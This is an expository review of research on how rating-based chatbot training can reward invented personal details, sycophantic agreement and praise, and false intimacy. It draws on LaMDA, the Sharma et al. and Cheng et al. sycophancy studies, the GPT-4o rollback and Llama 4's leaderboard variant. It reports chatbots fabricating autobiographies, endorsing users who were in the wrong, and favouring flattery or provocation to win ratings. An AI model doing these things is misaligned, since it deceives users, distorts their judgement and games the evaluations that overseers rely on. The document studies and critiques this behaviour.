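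The relation between reward and trait can also change as the model begins to produce kinds of replies that raters never saw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a case where the reward is true quality plus independent normal noise. Selecting replies for high reward then raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances, so quality should rise whenever the reward does. In the paper's experiments, quality did not always rise with the reward.

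## How specificity and interestingness can reward invented detail

A chatbot can make a reply more specific by stating a fact, asking a pointed question or making something up. Training on ratings of specificity or interestingness favours invention only if raters tend to score made-up replies higher than other replies. In the closest experiment, See and colleagues varied how specific a chatbot was and asked people why they found one version more interesting than another.

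### Rarer words and fuller lives

See and colleagues tested 28 versions of their chatbot, each rated by more than 100 crowdworkers. To control specificity, they needed something a computer could calculate, and they chose the rarity of words. If a collection contains R replies, and c<sub>w</sub> of them include the word w, then the word's rarity is:

IDF(w) = log(R / c<sub>w</sub>)

They rescaled this number so that the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1, then averaged it over the words in a reply. Suppose a collection has 100,000 replies, the most common word appears in half of them, and the rarest appears in one. A word that appears in 100 replies then scores about 0.57. The score depends only on how rare the words are, so "My sister breeds alpacas" gets the same score whether or not it is true.

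One way to raise specificity was to give rare words a bonus as the chatbot generated its reply. When someone mentioned studying law, the chatbot without a bonus answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A small bonus added the question "How long have you been studying?", which is slightly more specific but makes no claim. With a much larger bonus, the chatbot claimed a degree in a nonsensical reply, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". The other method, conditional training, taught the model to write at a requested level of rarity.

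In follow-up comparisons, crowdworkers read two conversations and chose the more interesting speaker. After See and colleagues discarded careless raters, about 300 judgements remained for each of three specific versions. The table shows these results beside the average ratings, from 1 to 4, given by people who had chatted with each version.

| Version | Word rarity | Chosen over baseline | Interesting | Makes sense | Fluent |
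|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.18 | – | 2.96 | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| Conditional training | 0.22 | 56.2% | 2.90 | 3.59 | 3.64 |
| Rare-word bonus of 4 | 0.21 | 75.5% | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Rare-word bonus of 6 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 3.06 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Rare-word bonus of 8 | 0.40 | not compared | 2.55 | 2.91 | 2.67 |

Word rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the conditionally trained version used words about as rare as those used by the version with a bonus of 4, yet won far fewer comparisons. It also asked fewer questions, which may have made it less interesting.

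Raters gave a short reason for each choice. The top reason for all three versions was "More information". For the version with a bonus of 4, the next was "They describe their life in more detail", so some raters found a speaker more interesting because it said more about its life.

The chatbot had not necessarily invented that fictional life. See and colleagues used the ConvAI2 task, so a chatbot that described its assigned persona in detail was doing what the task required. The rare-word bonus may have brought out more of the persona. People who had chatted with the baseline picked its persona out of two options 87% of the time, compared with 93% for the versions with a bonus of 4 or 6. But each version had only about 100 raters, so the six-point gap could easily be chance, and the figure for the conditionally trained version was 82%, below the baseline.

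The experiment therefore supports the claim that readers can find a speaker more interesting when it describes its life, but not a claim about lying. A chatbot that speaks as itself has no human life to describe, so any childhood or holiday it mentions is made up.

Ratings for sense and fluency also slipped when the bonus for specificity was 6, and collapsed when it was 8. But they fell because the sentences were garbled, so a well-formed false sentence would not have lowered them. Better models have largely removed this limit on specificity. When Google trained LaMDA on its quality and safety ratings, sensibleness and specificity rose together.

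### A fact check that exempted the speaker

Thoppilan and colleagues knew that language models produce plausible falsehoods, so they gave LaMDA a separate score for *groundedness*. Of the replies that made claims about the outside world, they calculated the percentage whose claims known sources could support. A related score, informativeness, is the number of these supported replies as a percentage of all replies.

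Claims about the speaker's own life count towards neither score. Under the rating instructions, information nobody can objectively verify, "such as claims about self", is not a factual claim. The paper contrasts a statement about Julius Caesar's birth, which needs a source, with "I baked three cakes last week", which doesn't. Thoppilan and colleagues explain that the model can make such claims on behalf of an improvised persona.

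This exemption can make a chatbot look more truthful than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 replies make claims about the outside world, and sources support 42 of those replies. Groundedness is 70% and informativeness is 42%. If the chatbot then replaces 10 of the unsupported replies with invented stories about baking, only 50 replies make claims that count, so groundedness rises to 84% while informativeness stays at 42%. The chatbot still makes things up as often as before, but nobody checks the baking stories.

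The exemption applied to training data as well as to scoring. When crowdworkers correcting LaMDA's replies judged that a reply made claims only about its improvised persona, they marked it "good" and moved on. A story about cakes could therefore enter the training data labeled "good".

Where the check did apply, it could work well. When one of the researchers asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft reply praised her work and added that she was one of the artists who had inspired Miró. That claim could arouse someone's curiosity, but it's almost certainly false, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. Before answering, LaMDA searched for the two names together and found no sign of a connection. It did find that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. The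 final reply included a link and replaced the Miró claim with this fact, which is true, equally specific and arguably as interesting.

When someone asked LaMDA whether it had ever bullied anyone, it answered that in first grade it had told a girl her hair looked like a Brillo pad, that it thought about this all the time, and "Im sorry, Heather." The reply is vivid and specific, and no search could refute it, because LaMDA never attended first grade and Heather didn't exist. Under the groundedness rules, the reply contains no factual claim.

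The model's habit of inventing personal details came from its original training data, and later training failed to remove it. Before any of that later training, the model had already invented a school memory of other children's name-calling when it was 13 or 14. The Heather example also comes from a table showing the effects of safety training, so the quality ratings alone can't be blamed for it.

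Other published examples show mixed results from teaching LaMDA to use a search tool. Before the change, it answered a question about lizards by claiming to have kept two bearded dragons as pets. Afterwards, it gave a fact about lizards' eyelids, with a link. But when a user asked how long pickling takes, the earlier model gave a general answer and the later one described its own habits ("I usually do them for a couple of hours"), with a link to a recipe. The recipe may support the pickling time, but not the claim that LaMDA makes pickles. Thoppilan and colleagues selected these examples, so they show what can happen but not how often.

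The overall scores are evidence against the simple claim that training for specificity makes a model say more false things. When training on quality and safety ratings made the largest model more specific, its groundedness also rose, from 57.9% to 67.9%, and its informativeness, the share of all replies with supported claims about the outside world, rose from 41.3% to 50.5%. The share of replies that made any such claim, supported or not (informativeness divided by groundedness), rose from about 71% to 74%, while the share with unsupported claims fell from about 30% to 24%.

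The model became both more specific and more reliable about outside facts. Two possible reasons are that the rubric required raters to fail factually wrong replies and that the safety training included rules against some kinds of misinformation. The exemption left invented experiences out of the count, so this finding doesn't cover them.

### When the source has no answer

Some chatbots must base their replies on a document. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a model receives a conversation and a Wikipedia passage. The goal is to produce replies with high *attribution*, meaning that the passage supports the information in the reply, and high *specificity*. The paper takes the term "specificity" from LaMDA but uses it to mean how well a reply fits the conversation, not how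 concrete its details are.

Experiments showed that a model can gain specificity at the expense of attribution, and vice versa. Hiding words of the source passage raised an automatic score for specificity and lowered the one for attribution, while hiding words of the conversation had the opposite effect. In the extreme case, a model could get a perfect attribution score by copying out the passage regardless of what the user asked.

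They then had people judge 100 examples from each of several models, with three judges per example. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The "control codes" model was trained to stay close to its source, and PLEDGE-KW planned its keywords before writing.

| Model | Specificity | Attribution | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodeca | 0.762 | 0.863 | 0.738 |
| T5 | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.697 |
| Control codes | 0.718 | 0.907 | 0.717 |
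| PLEDGE-KW | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.706 |

The control-codes model kept closest to its source and was also the least specific, but the evidence for this pattern is thin. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the differences in attribution could be due to chance, though the gap in specificity between the control-codes model and PLEDGE-KW is a little more than twice its standard error. The pattern doesn't hold for interestingness, where the control-codes model came second.

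Chawla and colleagues found it hardest to satisfy both aims when the passage did not answer the user's question. In one conversation, the user asked whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts, but the passage was only about their length. One version of PLEDGE began its reply with "i'm not sure" and then mentioned length. After the researchers adjusted its plan to improve the automatic scores, the reply became "yes they can range in length including their tail". It no longer admitted ignorance, and its "yes" did not answer either question. Human judges rarely preferred the adjusted versions, although the automatic scores favoured them.

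When the source doesn't answer a question, a fitting reply has to admit ignorance, ask something back or go beyond the source. A rubric that marks down "I don't know" discourages the first option. Chawla and colleagues, like the LaMDA team, told judges to check only information about the outside world, so a personal remark such as "I want to see that movie" needed no support and was an easy way to go beyond the source.

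### True for a person, false for a machine

Many of these remarks would be harmless if a person made them. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) measured how often ordinary conversation contains statements that a machine could not truthfully make. The study took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources and asked crowdworkers to imagine that the reply came from a machine, which was a humanoid robot for some raters and a chatbot from the year 2027 for others. Raters judged whether the machine could truthfully say the line and whether they would be comfortable if it did. Filtering out careless answers left ratings for 880 exchanges, from about four people each.

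Raters judged almost every line from a dataset about bookings and similar tasks possible for a machine. They judged about 20% of lines from Reddit impossible, along with about 30% of lines from a dataset in which paid workers got to know each other. For Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained partly on conversations of this kind, the share was about a third. It was highest, at about 45%, for the persona lines written for PersonaChat, the dataset behind See and colleagues' experiment. A chatbot that learns from such material will often sound like someone with a body and a past, even before anyone rates its replies.

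Raters were uncomfortable with about 30% of the persona lines. Even if they judged all of those lines impossible for a machine to say truthfully, they judged at least another 15% of the persona lines impossible but were comfortable hearing them from a machine. These raters had just considered whether each line could be true. Someone using a rubric that asks only whether a reply is specific has less reason to notice that a machine could not truthfully say it.

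Gros and colleagues warn that their data are noisy. More than half of the survey responses failed their quality checks, and of the 215 rater explanations they examined, the largest group (80) was too unclear to classify. Raters also judged isolated exchanges, and people might react differently in the middle of a conversation. Even so, the differences between sources are large, and the researchers recommend telling raters explicitly that the speaker is an AI.

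Developers of social chatbots might reply that a human-like character is the whole point. Fiction is legitimate when everyone understands it as fiction. When LaMDA played Mount Everest, for example, raters judged 91% of its messages consistent with the role. Users know that a mountain isn't really talking, and in that role LaMDA could still cite a source for Edmund Hillary's age when he reached the summit. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of how to detect psychological risks in chatbot conversations, similarly treats a model's claim to have had a childhood, a family or particular experiences as a risk factor, but not a clearly framed illustrative story.

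Questions about specificity and interestingness don't cover whether a reply is part of a role-play. An invented story about three cakes can therefore earn the same labels in a role-play that the user requested and in an answer to someone who wants baking advice.

Gros and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can take part in most casual conversation without pretending, since raters judged about 70% of the lines from ordinary chit-chat possible for a machine. Replies can also be specific without pretence, as the question about studying law and the fact about Gascoigne show.

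### Invented pasts in recent chatbots

Newer models still make these claims. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) gives real examples. In one, Meta AI mentioned an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit that I never ended up using". In another, Google's Gemini claimed to experience qualia (the felt qualities of experience) when eating pizza.

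*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) finds that how often a reasoning model invents a past depends heavily on the conversation. In a first test, with users who were coming to rely on the model, the rate was close to zero. In a later test, users described a concrete experience of their own and asked the model to respond in kind. It invented autobiography on about 40% of turns, with claims such as "I also grew up around the elderly". Under a plain assistant prompt, with no role to play, the rate was still 22%.

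Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate of invented personal detail from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated instruction did not have this effect. The model could therefore respond without inventing a life, but often didn't unless told to. The experiment doesn't identify the source of this habit. Either human conversation in the training data or later training on ratings could explain it.

Chatbots sometimes give less personal detail than people do. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compares AI and human replies to caregivers seeking support online. Even when researchers prompted the AI to sound like a fellow caregiver, its replies contained fewer linguistic traces of lived experience than those of human peers. But any such story from a chatbot is false, because unlike the human peers, it has no lived experience to draw on.

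### What raters do with a false detail

There is less evidence on whether raters prefer an answer because of its false details. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research on features that influence ratings even when raters aren't asked to judge them. People prefer replies that agree with them and overestimate the accuracy of assertive ones, and models that imitate human judgements favour longer replies. Each of these tendencies could help a reply with invented details, since such details add length and can make it sound assertive. But none of them shows that raters reward false detail as such, and true details would benefit too.

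The best evidence against a general reward for invented detail is still the ABC-Eval result from Finch and colleagues, in which sharing details of the chatbot's life predicted conversation quality poorly. But the study's instructions suggested that students could make up personal information to protect their privacy, so an invented life may have seemed normal in these conversations. More importantly, the students were rating overall quality. A rater can correctly mark "I baked three cakes last week" as specific to a conversation about baking without enjoying the conversation more. Training on the specificity label could therefore produce a chatbot that tells more false stories and is no better to talk to.

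A direct test would show raters several replies to the same remark, matched for length and fluency. One would contain a true fact, another an invented experience, and another a pointed question. The researchers would tell half the raters that the speaker is a program. If the invented experience scored well only among the other half, those raters would be rewarding a detail they took to be true.

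## How ratings reward agreement and praise

A chatbot can please someone by accepting a false belief, praising poor work or endorsing something the person did. All of these can be sycophancy, but raters need different knowledge to notice each one.

If a user believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and the chatbot agrees, a rater can look it up and catch the error. If the user shares a clumsy poem and the chatbot calls it moving, the rater has to judge the poem. If the user describes shouting at their sister and asks whether they were right, the rater has only the user's side of the story, and the chatbot's approval may look like kindness.

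It also matters whether raters judge their own conversations, because only then is the praise meant for them.

### False beliefs in early preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal.

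Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether a reply would win, though not always the strongest. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. The result is correlational, and some of the replies that matched a user's belief were presumably correct.

For one test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One reply agreed with the user, and another corrected the mistake and explained it. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder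 to recognise as false.

These crowdworkers didn't hold the beliefs themselves, so their mistakes show that a good argument can fool a rater, not that people enjoy agreement. The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, but that comparison was uneven because the bare correction gave no reasons and the agreeing reply was the best of thousands.

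This reward model had mixed effects. When it picked the best of up to 32 replies, its picks were less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But repeating users' mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

Biased praise for users' work also increased during that training. To measure it, Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. The assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. This is weaker evidence about raters than about the assistants, because nobody asked people whether they preferred the biased feedback.

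### Endorsing what people did

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on advice about personal conduct. Their *Science* study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of users' actions. A language model classified the replies, and the researchers calculated approvals as a share of replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

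| Prompts | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than people's |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

In the study's headline result, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The study doesn't make clear whether such figures are relative increases or differences in percentage points. For the general requests, the models' approval rate would be about 58% if the figure is a relative increase and about 87% if it is a difference in percentage points.

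A model that disagrees with Reddit might have different moral standards. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping team, tested this by giving models each side of 1,591 conflicts in turn. On average, the models cleared both parties of wrongdoing in 48% of the conflicts. A consistent moral standard would not usually produce that result, since the community had cleared the original posters and the other versions told the side of the person at fault.

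The *Science* study also included three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in one of four conflicts whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, though the participants didn't know about that judgment. Each participant read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

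The table shows the estimated effect of the approving replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | First imagined conflict (804 people) | Second imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
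| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by about 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet people rated the approving replies about 9–15% higher for quality. A developer who saw only the quality scores would conclude that approval had improved the chatbot.

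The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. Participants gave better ratings when they thought the author was human, but neither tone nor believed authorship significantly altered how approval affected their judgement of the conflict. Labelling the speaker as an AI may therefore do little to protect people from flattery about their own conduct.

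But the experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so they can't separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, no outside judge had decided who was at fault, so some people may have deserved the chatbot's support. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later reconciled.

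### Flattery in stored preferences

If people rate approving replies higher, the preferred replies in existing preference data should be more approving. In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues took 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets and 10,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, and compared the preferred replies with the rejected ones. They measured whether each reply validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing of the problem.

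| | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. One of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by an AI model, so those figures aren't based only on human ratings.

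On ELEPHANT's advice questions, models validated users in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The preference data used different prompts, but a five-point preference doesn't explain a 50-point gap unless training greatly amplified that preference or the models' validation also had other causes.

Preference data can change how often a model validates users. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply validated the user only if people had. Before this training, the model validated users on advice questions 59 percentage points more often than people did. Afterwards, it validated them 12 points less often than people did.

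These comparisons don't show whether the user deserved the validation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each reply agreed with them. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of the majority of human judges in 92% of 299 test cases.

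Researchers compared two datasets, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, with Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous replies. For each dataset, they took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more and subtracted the percentage in which it agreed less. A positive number means people tended to choose the reply that agreed more.

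| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons, both replies agreed equally strongly. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

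Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The HH-RLHF data fit this conclusion, since the margin was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, but the Chatbot Arena data fit less well. The largest margin in the table was Arena users' preference for agreement with invalid moral claims.

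Arena users vote on replies to their own prompts, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. People may mind agreement less when the claim is their own, which would also fit the *Science* experiments. But the prompts and models also differed between the datasets, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

### Substance and flattery in HUMAINE

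HUMAINE's participants also judge models in their own conversations, and they reward useful content more than flattery. Prolific used language models to score each conversation on features such as how well the replies achieved the user's goal and how much unfounded praise they contained. Wins by a more effective answer that didn't rely on length or flattery were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering.

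According to Prolific, surface appeal decided 6.6% of contests at first and nearly 9% more recently. If substance decided 2.49 contests for every one decided by surface appeal, it would account for roughly another 16–22%, which leaves most contests in neither group.

Prolific also estimated the effect of each feature as an *odds ratio*. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1. The odds ratio is the number that multiplies those odds when one side's advantage on a feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between the two sides.

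The pooled odds ratio for sycophancy was 1.33, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 57%. But this figure mixes the effect of flattery with other differences between models. Suppose people don't care about flattery, and model X beats model Y 60% of the time because it knows more. If X also flatters more than Y by one standard deviation, flattery will appear to have an odds ratio of 1.5.

To correct for this, Prolific added a Bradley–Terry score for each model's overall strength:

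log(odds that A wins) = (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>) + b(x<sub>A</sub> − x<sub>B</sub>)

Here s is a model's strength, x is the amount of flattery in its replies, and e<sup>b</sup> is the odds ratio for flattery. In the example, the strength scores account for all of X's wins, so b is zero and the odds ratio is 1.

| Feature | Odds ratio, pooled | Odds ratio, controlling for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest, with the control |
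|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

A more flattering reply has a small advantage even after accounting for the strength of the two models, while a longer reply has none. Flattery was almost unrelated to how well a reply achieved the user's goal (a correlation of 0.04), and its advantage remained after Prolific also controlled for goal achievement.

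The control reduces the effect of sycophancy by about 60% on the log scale. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this explanation seems backwards. Weak models lose more often, so if they were also the most sycophantic, the pooled odds ratio should be lower than the controlled one. It is higher, which suggests that the models that won more often also had higher sycophancy scores. The controlled figure is the better estimate of the effect of sycophancy itself.

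The 1.12 figure is only an estimate, because language models scored the conversations. If they sometimes scored warmth as flattery, the figure may partly reflect a preference for friendliness. Random scoring errors, on the other hand, could mean that the true effect of flattery is larger.

Newer models in HUMAINE were not more sycophantic than older ones. The correlation between the order in which models arrived and their sycophancy was about 0.01, and one developer's flagship went from among the most sycophantic to roughly neutral in a single generation. Developers can therefore limit flattery even though raters slightly reward it. But as models become closer in quality, more contests are nearly tied on substance, and Prolific expects flattery to decide more of them.

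### Sycophancy before preference training

Even if raters reward flattery, a model may have learned it elsewhere. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers in a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, before any training on preferences.

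The researchers tested three models before and after preference training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another measured how often it echoed the user's opinions, and the third used ELEPHANT's questions. This gave nine before-and-after comparisons.

In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The largest rise was in how often the model Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions, which went from 84.8% to 92.0%.

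Preference training was clearly not the main source of sycophancy in these models. Ratings could still have influenced them indirectly, because developers, including OpenAI, often use answers from existing models in supervised fine-tuning, and those models may have learned from ratings. Preference training also did not remove the sycophancy. Similarly, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues argue that training should have eliminated this if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

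### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest case in which a developer linked sycophancy to user ratings. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train it, and those users had no rubric for what counted as good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

OpenAI's fuller account, published on 2 May, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the thumbs signal, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

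An invented example shows how giving more weight to user ratings could make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs ratings from users give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.64. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, even though users rated both replies the same way as before.

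The user tests before the launch also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it because the user tests were favourable.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were used in both training and approving the model. If users tended to reward flattery, that bias would have made the model more flattering and also improved its test results.

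OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs signal. Memory may also have contributed, since the company had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored it along with other signals after the launch, and within two days could see that the model was not behaving as intended. People may like a flattering reply at first but tire of a chatbot that flatters them every day.

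### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

The other prominent case from that month involved Chatbot Arena, by then also called LMArena. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the model Llama 4 Maverick and cited a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* explains that this score was just below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the tested version was not the one Meta had released to the public.

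LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder reports that the version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena's *Sentiment Control* found that the model fell in the rankings after an adjustment for style and tone, and that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

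A chatbot can be cheerful without praising the user, for example when it explains photosynthesis enthusiastically. The published evidence shows that voters preferred a version customised to their tastes and that this version had a distinctive style, but not that it agreed with more false beliefs or praised more poor work.

It is also unclear how ratings shaped this version, because Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the version differed from the public one. The company could have trained it on people's votes, written instructions for a livelier style, or tested many versions and entered the most popular one.

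Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Meta could have arrived at the lively style just by entering the most popular variant, without any training on votes.

Picking the highest of many scores also favors variants that were lucky. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of contests, so luck alone probably can't explain the public version's much lower rank.

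Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies favouring large companies and says that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has capacity to test. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena argues that if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on what people are voting for. In the *Science* experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

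## How enjoyment and empathy ratings can reward false intimacy

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their dog has died at fourteen. One reply is "I'm so sorry. Fourteen years is a long time. What was she like?" Another is "I cried when I read that. I lost my own dog last spring, and I'll be thinking about you all night." Both are warm, but the second is false intimacy because it invents tears, a bereavement and a night of worry.

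Warmth is often the right response, and people value it. In the ABC-Eval study, labels for emotional understanding helped predict how highly students rated a conversation. But a question about enjoyment can't separate warmth from false intimacy. If 100 people give the first reply an average of 3.4 out of 4 and another 100 give the second 3.6, a developer who keeps the higher-scoring reply has chosen the one with a made-up bereavement, and the raters may never have considered whether it was true.

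Asking whether people want to continue the conversation has the same problem, since someone may go back to a chatbot because it seems to care about them. Asking about empathy may be worse, because a chatbot's false claim "I cried when I read that" sounds more empathetic than "I'm so sorry".

### Showing interest and provoking replies

A chatbot can seem interested in someone just by asking questions. In the experiment by See and colleagues, scores for enjoyment and listening peaked when the chatbot asked far more questions than people did. Even when almost every reply contained a question, only 11.9% of raters said the chatbot asked too much.

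A chatbot can ask about a user's dog without pretending to have owned one, so asking questions is not in itself false intimacy. But questions can create closeness. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment in which people readily shared personal details when a chatbot asked deeper questions, and this made the chatbot seem more responsive to them.

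Developers can also skip the raters and learn from what users do. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from the public chatbot BlenderBot, along with the messages people sent back. They labelled each reply as good or bad according to the user's next message. The signals were whether the user answered, how long the answer was, and whether it sounded positive or joyful.

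For each signal, the researchers trained a model to predict the label. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system kept the one with the best predicted label. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and a language model checked both for unwanted behaviour. In the table, a version's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

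| Signal used to choose replies | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Answer has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Answer has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Answer is positive, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
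| Answer is joyful, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

Pang and colleagues treat the first three signals as approximations of conversation length, although each covers only the next message. They suggest that these signals favoured provocation because antagonised people often write back. An angry tirade counts as a success if the signal is a long answer, but not if it is joy.

Training for engagement can therefore make a chatbot more quarrelsome instead of warmer, depending on how the developer measures engagement. Crowdworkers might not have caught the problem, since the version chosen for long answers had the biggest lead despite its unfriendly replies.

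Selecting for joy made replies friendlier but not more sincere. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version. If so, the small rise in insincerity could easily be chance and the rise in controversial replies to 24.5% is borderline, but the fall to 8.5% probably isn't chance.

### What happens after the first conversation

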